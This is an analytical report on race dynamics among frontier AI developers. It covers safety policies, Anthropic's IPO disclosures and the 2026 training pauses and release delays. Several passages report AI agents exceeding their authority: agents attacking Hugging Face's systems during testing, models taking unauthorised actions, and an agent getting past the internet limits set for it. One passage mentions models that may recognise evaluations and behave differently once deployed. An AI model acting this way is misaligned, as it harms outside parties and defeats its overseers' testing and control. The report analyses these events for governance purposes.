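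Firms gain from pacing together only if the danger of racing outweighs the extra profit it brings. Suppose the firms' profits would grow by 20 percent a year if both raced, and that safety research moves at half their top speed. If both paced, their profits would grow by 10 percent a year, so joint pacing is worth more to them than joint racing only if racing carries a yearly risk of disaster of at least about 10 percent. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' own lost profits as the cost of a disaster. If the firms also cared about the harm to everyone else, pacing would be easier to sustain.

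They also find that pacing is harder to keep up when firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. American developers already keep some models unreleased for months, so verification would have to cover the models companies use internally as well as those they sell.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported in July 2026 that more than 1,200 people had signed the AI employees' open letter on pacing, and that signatories acknowledged that no company could slow down alone. A company cannot slow down alone in either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, so we can't tell from this which one the companies are in. Executives who say they would slow down if others did are describing an assurance game, but executives of a company that planned to cheat would say the same.

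Whether a company will slow down depends largely on how dangerous it thinks racing is. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between states to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is a trust dilemma, because the dangers are so extreme that each side should prefer mutual restraint to winning. The same reasoning applies to companies, but only to those that agree the danger is that great. If one developer puts the risk at 60 percent and its rival puts it at 30 percent, the first needs only assurance that the second will hold back, while the second will cheat unless something stops it. An agreement between them would need enforcement, even though verification would satisfy the first.

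### What the models leave out

The 2013 model has one race and one prize. Real developers release a new model every few months, and first place changes hands often. A company that loses one round can win the next, so losing matters less and restraint is less frightening. Repeated rounds also encourage cooperation, because a company that cheats can expect others to retaliate later. Askell and colleagues warn, though, that very rapid progress would make the race more like a single round. If recursive self-improvement let the winner of one generation pull away for good, the 2013 model would be more realistic than it looks.

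Revenue is missing too. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) uses a model with many rounds, in which teams share income from the AI market in proportion to their speed. A company that slows down then loses income each round as well as its place, so it can buy less computing power. But customers may pay more for a system they trust, and a company sometimes benefits from waiting. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms may hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments, but also that being first can tempt firms to deploy too early.

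Some models of the race also assume that companies cannot affect how fast safety knowledge grows. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) acknowledges this as a limitation, along with its assumption of two identical players. In practice, a leader can use the time it gains well or badly, and it may learn more from a month of testing a strong AI model than from a month of testing a weak one.

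Finally, Armstrong and colleagues assume a fixed number of teams. If the leading American companies held back together, developers a few months behind would have a better chance of catching up, and investors would have more reason to fund them. The strongest of those newcomers would then limit how cautious the leaders could be, and its enmity might be higher than theirs.

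## What companies' policies and finances show about the pressure

If the race models are right, a company will promise caution only when it is well ahead or trusts its rivals to be cautious too. The leading developers' safety policies now contain promises with roughly these conditions. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 also required it to describe its commercial position in detail in a prospectus. Both the policies and the prospectus come from interested parties, but critics can later hold a company to either, and courts can hold it to a prospectus.

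### Promises that depend on rivals

In a frontier safety policy, a developer names the capabilities it considers dangerous and the safeguards it will have in place before a model reaches them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic promised that, whatever other developers did, it would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

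Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, released in February 2026. Version 3.4, from July 2026, justifies this by arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Armstrong and colleagues' race model supports this argument, since in the model a leader that takes too many precautions loses to a less safe system. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it dropped the pledge because of a forecast.

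Two of Anthropic's remaining commitments about competitors concern "highly capable" models, which are roughly those that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that double the pace of AI progress. Under a third commitment, Anthropic will try to match any safeguard a competitor introduces if it is a significant improvement and Anthropic could copy it at similar or lower cost, but it will not necessarily delay anything to do so.

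OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its own protections stronger than the other developer's. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework treat some protections as recommendations to the whole industry, and whether the company adopts them may depend on whether others do.

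| Policy | Condition | Promise | Game it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 to early 2026 | None | Pause if safeguards are not ready | Caution is best whatever rivals do |
| Anthropic, when ahead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delay until the risk is contained or the lead is gone | Either game, since caution costs little |
| Anthropic, when rivals are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can show that it has contained the risk | Match or exceed their precautions, with delays if needed | Assurance game |
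| OpenAI | No rival has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Keep its own requirements unchanged | Assurance game that starts from trust |
| Google DeepMind | Other developers adopt similar protections | May adopt the costlier protections | Assurance game |

OpenAI has safeguards in place but may lower them after a rival's reckless release. Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals applies only once it has strong evidence that all of them are careful, which is harder to get the more competitors there are. If three rivals each independently have an 88 percent chance of being careful, the chance that all three are is only 68 percent. One careless developer could therefore release Anthropic from its promise, permit OpenAI to relax its rules and give Google DeepMind a reason not to adopt some protections.

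Anthropic's promise to delay when it is ahead would rarely apply. In the standard example, its nearest rival is two months behind, so the rival will "soon" have a comparable model on any ordinary reading of the word. Anthropic also decides for itself whether the conditions hold, and admits that it will often lack the information to judge. The policy still lets Anthropic be more cautious than it has promised, as it was when it delayed training its next model in November.

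### What Anthropic told investors

Before Anthropic made its prospectus public on 26 October, Wang and Soni (2026) saw a draft, which they describe in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. In the draft, the company attributed its customers' usage, and so its revenue, to new models, and called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development". According to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old.

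A company that released nothing for six months would not necessarily lose that 80 percent of its revenue. Many customers move from an old Claude model to a newer one, and would keep paying for the old one if no competitor offered anything better. The revenue a company would lose by waiting depends on what competitors release in the meantime.

According to TechCentral.ie, Anthropic also warned investors that its safety measures could make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious competitors. The newsletter writer thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators on its own but would limit its pace only if the whole industry did. thezvi also concluded that the company's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Five weeks later, Amodei asked Congress for a speed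 limit on that process. The two positions are compatible if the limit applies to every competitor.

Lawyers write risk warnings partly to protect a company from lawsuits, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes IPO expert Jay Ritter saying that long lists of risks are common. A warning that safety work "could" slow progress is therefore weak evidence that it does. But thezvi thinks Anthropic played down its willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal company. If so, the filing shows what Anthropic's managers thought investors wanted to hear, which is itself evidence of pressure.

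### The money at stake

Anthropic's revenue rose from a little over $2.5 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $33.24 billion in the same months of 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, 47 percent more than in the second quarter, but an operating profit of $974 million became an operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic mainly attributed the loss to having to buy $5 billion of computing power at short notice, at much higher prices than under long-term contracts, according to the German report *Anthropic-IPO*.

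The same report puts Anthropic's payment commitments at about $901 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. About $71 billion falls due in the year from September 2026, and about $452 billion in total by the end of 2030. Annual revenue at the third quarter's rate would be about $68 billion, slightly less than the first year's payments. From late 2027 to the end of 2030, the payments average about $117 billion a year. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having these fixed costs while customers mostly pay by use.

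Anthropic can still afford a short delay. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the listing and an accompanying private sale of shares raised another $107.3 billion. If a six-week delay stopped revenue growth for six weeks and had no other effect, then at the third quarter's growth rate, revenue would afterwards be about 17.5 percent below its previous path. That is about $3 billion a quarter, based on third-quarter revenue. With nearly $240 billion, Anthropic could cover that shortfall for a long time, but it could not afford years without growth, because its payments will soon be far larger than its present revenue.

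Companies also seem able to survive falling behind for a few months. TechCentral.ie reports that Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 145 percent in the second quarter to nearly 50 percent in the third. thezvi attributes the slowdown partly to models that users liked less than its rivals', though customers' worries about data retention and a summer lull may also have contributed. In the terms of the race models, losing one round hurts a company but falls far short of the ruin that would push enmity to 1.

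According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), prospective buyers thought in early October that Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion, then lowered their estimate to between $1.4 and $1.5 trillion after the company briefed them on its finances. OpenAI reportedly told its investors that growth had accelerated after it launched GPT-6 Astra, with annualised revenue reaching $50 billion. It was raising money at the time, so it had a strong incentive to credit its new model.

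Anthropic's shareholders cannot force it to go faster by voting. Its seven co-founders together control 50.1 percent of the votes, and a trust with no financial stake elects four of the seven directors. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its managers must weigh shareholders' interests against its stated purpose. Investors can still sell, which would lower the wealth of staff and founders, and the founders cannot sell most of their shares for up to a year. Khaleej Times reported that Amodei told CNBC Anthropic hopes to borrow, so lenders matter too. If Anthropic still makes its caution depend on its rivals despite its protection from shareholders, competition for customers and computing power probably matters more than shareholders' votes.

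### How closely releases follow one another

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei called for a slower pace. *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, in the Swedish outlet Dagens PS, cites Reuters as reporting that the model was meant to counter OpenAI's success with GPT-6 Astra, released earlier that month. Anthropic said it wanted to slow down models that could fully automate AI research, and that its current models could not do this.

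Opus 5.5 was the fifth version of Opus since February, counting Opus 4.6, so a new one arrived about every two months. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). For a company that releases a model every two months, a six-week delay would take up most of the time between releases.

Companies can keep a fast schedule without testing less, because they can test one model while training the next. The clearest report of shortened testing is from April 2025, when the Financial Times wrote that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside testers from months to days. People familiar with the tests blamed competition, while OpenAI credited more efficient and partly automated testing, and both explanations can be true. Anthropic concedes in its prospectus that new models could arrive too quickly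 for it to evaluate and safeguard them.

### Whether unsafe products sell

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, thinks a developer that gets safety wrong would lose customers and fix the problem to win them back, without any agreement or law. Anthropic similarly tells investors that "the market will reward" building safe systems.

Business customers do have this power. Two clients account for about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026), and Dagens PS notes that many of Anthropic's largest customers have no long contracts. *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, from the investment research firm Morningstar, lists lost trust among business customers as one possible consequence of a failure. Zuckerberg is probably right about failures that clients notice, such as an AI agent deleting their files, because those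 clients can stop paying.

But the same customers can switch just as easily to a more capable model. At Vercel, a platform that routes requests to many AI models, Anthropic received nearly two thirds of customers' spending even though cheaper open models processed more than half of the text. Customers evidently pay extra for Claude, but the figures don't show whether they do so for its safety or its capability. Anthropic calls the return on its safety spending unclear. It says about 6 percent of its research computing went to safety in a sample week in July.

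Zuckerberg's argument is weakest where the harm falls on people who aren't the developer's customers. If an AI model helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers, the criminal is satisfied with the product, and the hospital may never have bought anything from the developer. OpenAI was still testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so they had no buyers who could have punished the company by refusing to pay.

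Courts can close part of this gap by making developers compensate outsiders. But Anthropic doubts that any insurer, or perhaps even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident, and a company cannot pay out more than it is worth. At the offer price, Anthropic's outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion. That might cover the hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that Amodei fears a rogue swarm of agents could cause, but not a disaster that killed millions of people.

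In a passage quoted by Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic warns that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. A careless company therefore bears only part of the loss it causes. Careful companies have a reason to want rules for the others, but they cannot escape the damage by slowing down on their own.

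### The race to the top

Amodei relies less on customers noticing harm. His main evidence for the "race to the top", his name for a careful company's influence on its rivals, comes from recruiting. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always take much more interest in the practice. He expects published safety techniques to spread the same way.

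The history of safety policies supports him up to a point. OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. GovAI notes that such policies became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. More recently, Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators the same day Amodei announced it (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*).

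These practices require companies to spend money and give up some secrecy, but cause little delay. Even so, thezvi reports that the companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. The companies weakened promises that could delay them by months. By February 2026, all three had policies that let their caution depend on what others did. Anthropic's commitment to copy a rival's better safeguard has the same limit, since it applies only when copying is no more expensive for Anthropic than it was for the rival, and doesn't require a delay.

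Recruiting is also an imperfect signal. thezvi points out that applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite its safety practices whether or not those practices drew them there. Some clearly mean it. According to the newsletter The State of AI, Jacob Coxon joined in 2026 because of the company's reputation for safety. He told the Wall Street Journal that its safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving ahead. He resigned in September, warning that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Another safety researcher, Joe Benton, had left two weeks earlier and said that the companies were underinvesting in safety. Such departures can embarrass a company into doing more, but they also leave its decisions to people less worried about its pace.

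## When one company slows down alone

Anthropic and OpenAI each held back a model or a training run more than once in 2026, without any promise that their rivals would do the same. In models of AI races, the leading company can hold back without falling behind for about as long as its lead lasts, or longer if the runner-up is careful too. These pauses are only a rough test of that prediction, because most of the information about them comes from the companies themselves.

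### Four months without Mythos

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February. In April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, called it too dangerous for the public, and gave access only to a small group of partners working on defence against hackers. It made models of this class generally available in June, once it had stronger safeguards against their use for hacking. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's later claim that the wait had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

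Four months is twice the company lead in the standard example, so if Amodei is right, Anthropic was further ahead in the spring than any company was in the autumn. Outsiders can hardly check this because few of them could use the model. Anthropic kept selling less capable models, including Opus 4.7, so it gave up the extra revenue Mythos would have brought but not its existing sales. The government suspended Anthropic models in June, which makes the cost of the company's own delay harder to isolate.

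In October Anthropic said that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Anthropic therefore had this ability for about eight months before a Chinese developer came close, but sold it to the general public for only about four of those months. In return, the partners working on defence could use the model for about two months, from April to June, before ordinary customers and any criminals among them. However, an unauthorised group got access on the day Anthropic announced the model, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

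In a reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, Amodei listed the Mythos delay among nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially. Most of the others, such as strict filters on biology questions, support for California's SB 53 and a refusal to sell to companies controlled from China, lost the company money or goodwill. Only the Mythos delay clearly lost it time. Calvin's list of Anthropic's conduct included deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that the nine decisions were expensive but thinks that in several cases other considerations left the company little choice.

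### Pauses after incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in the summer after their models took unauthorised actions. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, and Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, according to Nolan (2026). One of Anthropic's incidents happened during a hacking test by Britain's AI Security Institute.

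Besides pausing some training, Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, assigned its pretraining researchers to build safeguards, and stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its normal work.

The two pauses probably overlapped, so neither company had much chance to gain on the other. OpenAI also held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Six days later it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which went to the top of Epoch's index. Anthropic's weeks without new features were in the third quarter, so they may have contributed to the slowdown in its revenue growth.

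OpenAI's next pause was broader. In September an agent in a training run got outside the limits the company had set for it. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within what OpenAI had authorised it to do.

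OpenAI did not release a stronger model until 17 November, when it launched GPT-6.2 Astra (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). That was nearly 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra, and two and a half to seven weeks after the shelved model's release date, which had been planned for some time in October. In the meantime, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, and Google released Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon.

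OpenAI lost ground on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, where Carbon overtook GPT-6 Astra and had a lower price at launch. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) gives the scores after OpenAI's November release as 65 for Fable 5.2, 62 for GPT-6.2 Astra, 60 for Carbon and about 57 for GPT-6 Astra. By then OpenAI had also cut the price of its top model by 20 percent. On OpenAI's own figures, GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work at about a twentieth of the cost. Nobody can tell how GPT-6.1 Astra would have scored, so OpenAI's decision to shelve it may account for all or very little of the lost ground.

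### Anthropic's delay of its next model

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident prompted the delay, but he also wrote, in a passage StanislavKrym quotes, that the next generation required better alignment and security than Anthropic had at the time. The company was therefore closing a gap it had found in its own protections, especially those against theft of a model's parameters.

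*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from the teams that advance its models to safety projects. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) adds that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, delayed full internal use of one frontier model, and stopped general release of new ones. The company intends to resume those releases when it can detect misuse better.

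Anthropic had already released its newest products, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. It was therefore in first place on the Artificial Analysis index when the hold on releases began. The harm from the training delay will appear only when the next generation is late, some time in 2027.

In his November essay, Amodei rejects stopping altogether as infeasible and undesirable, mainly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He writes that Anthropic would stop, however, if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain how the company would recognise that point.

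Anthropic's shares had fallen below their offer price of $83 the week before the essay. They rose on the day it appeared, but the rise is not a clear measure of what investors thought the delay would cost. Tech Trenches points out that MSCI, which compiles share indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close. Funds that track the indexes had to buy the shares regardless of the delay.

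### How much danger the delay postpones

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a six-week delay to one training run postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, or roughly 8 to 12 hours per week of delay. He thinks the estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay with the models they already have, and much of what they learn will carry over to the run that starts in January.

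If Anthropic pauses training alone, its market position may suffer far more than the arrival of the most dangerous systems is delayed, because customers compare available models and Anthropic will release its next one later than planned. A developer can thus use up most of its company lead while barely changing when those systems arrive. The delay is useful mainly because of the work Anthropic does during it. If Anthropic makes the parameters of its next model harder to steal, that protection remains when training resumes, and it also protects the national lead.

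Anthropic's waiting period affects the speed of research more directly. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. If a new frontier model arrived every two months, capabilities researchers would go without the newest one nearly a quarter of the time.

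A developer that waits before using a new model would still have its predecessor, which is only slightly weaker. Gould and Bostock (2026) therefore find in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by just 37 days. Lifland estimates a delay of about two weeks for the full automation of AI research and four weeks for the automation of nearly all white-collar work. All these estimates assume that the developer keeps the rule while AI takes over its own development, when the temptation to drop it would be strongest. They also come from versions of one forecasting model, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

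Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment, says the company may lengthen them, and wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days of everyone. The Straits Times attributes the gap between the two figures to competitive pressure on AI companies, which fits the race models. Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety work, and Tech Trenches notes that the company has not said whether anyone will check the 14 days or publish a log of them. The outside evaluators now working inside the company might be able to do this.

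### What the rivals did

Google sped up its releases. It put out its four Gemini 4 models within seven weeks, counting from the end of September, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). The last, Gemini 4 Neon, came out on 18 November, after Anthropic had decided to delay its training and a day after OpenAI released its new Astra. Freedom Bunker reports that Google's Logan Kilpatrick said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, the process that Amodei wants to slow.

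How far this moved Google up depends on the ranking. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) announced on 28 October that Carbon led its general index, but Fable 5.2 took first place 12 days later, and Neon entered third. On Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, Claude Opus 5.5 led the text ranking in late September with 1,509 points. Google passed it within days and held the top three places by 22 November (杨, *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三*, 2026). Carbon's 19-point lead over Opus 5.5's opening score is small: voters would prefer Carbon in about 53 percent of comparisons. Fable 5.2 still led Arena's separate ranking of agents.

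Price may matter more to customers than these differences. In Artificial Analysis's tests of coding agents, Neon scored 59 and Fable 5.2 scored 58, but Neon cost $6.86 a task and Fable 5.2 cost $15.47. Anthropic would have faced this competition even if it had not delayed a model. But a company that holds back its next model must wait longer to answer a cheaper rival with a better product.

Some restraint did spread. By the autumn OpenAI and Google were giving selected users their strongest models first, as Anthropic had done before them. OpenAI did this out of concern about hacking. Google, which did it with both Argon and Carbon, said less about its reasons when it announced the models. A company might also limit access at first because it is short of computing power. Limiting early access delays sales a little but doesn't slow research, which probably helps explain why rivals were willing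 to do it.

By early December, no rival had announced that it would delay a training run because Anthropic had. On the day of Amodei's essay, OpenAI published a statement in which Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, said the company would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every frontier developer to make the same commitment. Tech Trenches calls the two announcements a "chorus" and points out that OpenAI's had no numerical threshold, timetable or means of enforcement. OpenAI had slowed down in the autumn by about as much as Anthropic planned to, but because of its own safety problems.

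### Doubts about the delay

Outsiders know the original date of Anthropic's training run only from Anthropic. Under StanislavKrym's post, a reader, Archimedes, asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and was moving its computers to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose Anthropic if it were using the announcement as cover.

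Tech Trenches regards the announcement as marketing, because Anthropic had already listed the delay among the risks in its October prospectus, saying it had put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month". After the listing, the company presented the same delay as leadership on safety. But the prospectus is also the best evidence that the delay is real, since a false statement in it could expose the company to lawsuits, and Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something. It is unclear whether Anthropic would have moved the date anyway for technical reasons.

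The incidents also make motives hard to read. A company whose agents have attacked someone else's computers has to stop and repair its training to avoid lawsuits, regulatory action and further attacks, whether or not it cares about the pace of AI. OpenAI's pauses are therefore weak evidence that a leading company will give up time as a precaution. The Mythos delay and Anthropic's postponed training run are better evidence, although in both cases the company also had a commercial interest in appearing careful.

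### How far one company can go

The table compares the delays of known length with the standard example. It treats every week of delay the same, which overstates the setback from pausing training while other research continues.

| What the company held back | Length | Share of a two-month company lead | Share of a nine-month national lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: general release of Mythos | 4 months | 200 percent | 44 percent |
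| OpenAI: some training, August | 2 weeks | 25 percent | 6 percent |
| OpenAI: a stronger Astra, from October to 17 November | 2.5 to 7 weeks | About 30 to 80 percent | 6 to 17 percent |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least 6 weeks | At least 75 percent | At least 17 percent |

OpenAI's experience in the autumn fits the race models best. In September its lead over Anthropic on Epoch's index was equivalent to less than two months of progress, and after 11 weeks without a stronger model it was behind on the Artificial Analysis index. Anthropic's current lead on the Artificial Analysis index is no safer. The best scores rose from about 57 to 65 in the nine and a half weeks between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2. At that rate, Anthropic's three-point lead over GPT-6.2 Astra is equivalent to a little under four weeks of progress, which is shorter than the delay it has announced. This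 rough conversion ignores unreleased models, but it suggests that Anthropic may lose first place before its next model is ready.

One company can therefore slow down for a few weeks safely and for perhaps two months at some risk. The Mythos case suggests that a company unusually far ahead can slow down for longer, but only if Amodei's estimate of that lead is right.

A careful company may end a delay well before it expects a rival to overtake it. RogerDearnaley, another reader of StanislavKrym's post, explains Anthropic's position with an example. Suppose its managers think that powerful AI has an 80 percent chance of going well if they build it quickly, but only 60 percent if a rival does. Stopping alone would then lower the chance of a good outcome. On these figures, a delay with a 25 percent risk of losing first place would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of success to about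 87 percent when the company stayed first. If the risk were 50 percent, the delay would have to make success certain when the company stayed first.

These thresholds depend on how much the managers distrust their rivals. If they gave a rival a 75 percent chance of success, a delay with a 50 percent risk of losing first place would only have to raise their own chance from 80 to 85 percent to break even.

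## Voluntary commitments and industry bodies

A developer that will not slow down alone might do so if its rivals slowed down too. Companies can promise this to one another without a law, and the leading developers have made several joint promises about safety since 2023. But a voluntary scheme can free part of the national lead for safety only if it meets four conditions. It must include every developer near the frontier, because the group can wait only until the best outsider catches up. It must define what members will hold off on, such as a training run or a release, precisely enough for everyone to know when a member has broken the agreement. Members must be able to show one another that they are complying. And a member must lose more by breaking the agreement than it gains by getting ahead.

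### Promises to governments in 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, and nine more companies signed within about a year. They promised, among other things, to test their models internally and externally before release, to protect unreleased model weights from theft, and to report publicly what their models could do, but no company promised to wait for another.

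*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies on what they had disclosed about keeping these promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was about 50 percent. On protecting unreleased parameters, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. A company that scored zero may still protect its parameters, and it might have good reason not to discuss its security, but its rivals can't tell from its disclosures whether it is keeping the promise.

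In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies made a promise much closer to pacing. Each would publish a framework naming the level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. The signatories included xAI, which had not joined the White House commitments, and the Chinese company Z.ai, then known as Zhipu. Four more companies signed later.

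*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the twelve companies that had published frameworks by then. Z.ai had not published one. The frameworks scored between 8 and 35 percent on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. xAI met the February 2025 deadline with a draft and published a full version in August.

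The same month, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published details of its safety testing only weeks later. The company replied that it was keeping its commitments, and nobody had the authority to settle the dispute.

In the Seoul commitments, companies promised not to develop a model that was too dangerous, with no exception for what competitors did. The leading developers have since written such exceptions into their policies. Each company set its own thresholds under the commitments, so it could loosen its policy without formally breaking its promise, but the change made the promise much less valuable to competitors.

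### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI safety, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the next year, but xAI did not. The Forum publishes technical guidance on topics such as testing for dangerous capabilities, and it helped set up a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research.

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its members had agreed to share information about flaws in their models, threats to them, and capabilities of concern. This lets one company fix a weakness that another has found. The agreement doesn't require anyone to act on a dangerous capability, and the Forum doesn't control when its members train or release models. Members could still use the Forum to share the warnings that a coordinated pause would need.

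### How a coordinated pause would work

Alaga and Schuett (2023) of GovAI set out such a scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*. It has five steps:

1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development work.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work of their own.
4. Researchers analyse the capability, and the developers put precautions in place.
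5. Work resumes only when the developers have met agreed safety thresholds.

The third step lets a company pause without losing first place. In the standard example, a company that stops alone for four months loses first place after two. If its nearest rival stops for the same four months, the company is still two months ahead afterward, and the country's lead falls from nine months to five.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ in what would lead developers to pause. Developers could pause voluntarily, under public pressure. They could sign an agreement to pause under stated conditions. They could hire a single auditor to test all their models, and pause if any model failed. Or a law could require the tests and the pause. They consider the idea promising but see practical and legal obstacles, above all antitrust law.

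In the two weaker versions, developers test their own models, so a developer that wants to avoid a pause can run easy tests. It has a motive to do so, because under this scheme a failed test stops its work and reveals to its rivals what it has just achieved. An auditor would not have that motive, but even an honest one may find testing harder in future. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects models to become better at recognising when someone is evaluating them, so a model might pass a test and then behave differently in use.

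### From the July letter to a standards body

Senior signatories of "Pacing the Frontier", the AI employees' open letter of July 2026, included Amodei and several of his co-founders, Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a slowdown later, with a third party to support it.

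The request is mainly about verification, which a company would need before it could trust its rivals to hold back. It was also easy to sign, since asking a government to develop tools doesn't slow a company down, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios.

By September, Altman had told OpenAI's staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary safety pause with its rivals. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported this the day before Amodei published his essay on pacing. OpenAI was then so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Such a company gives up less by pausing a training run, because it can use the chips to serve customers, but its concern about safety may still be sincere.

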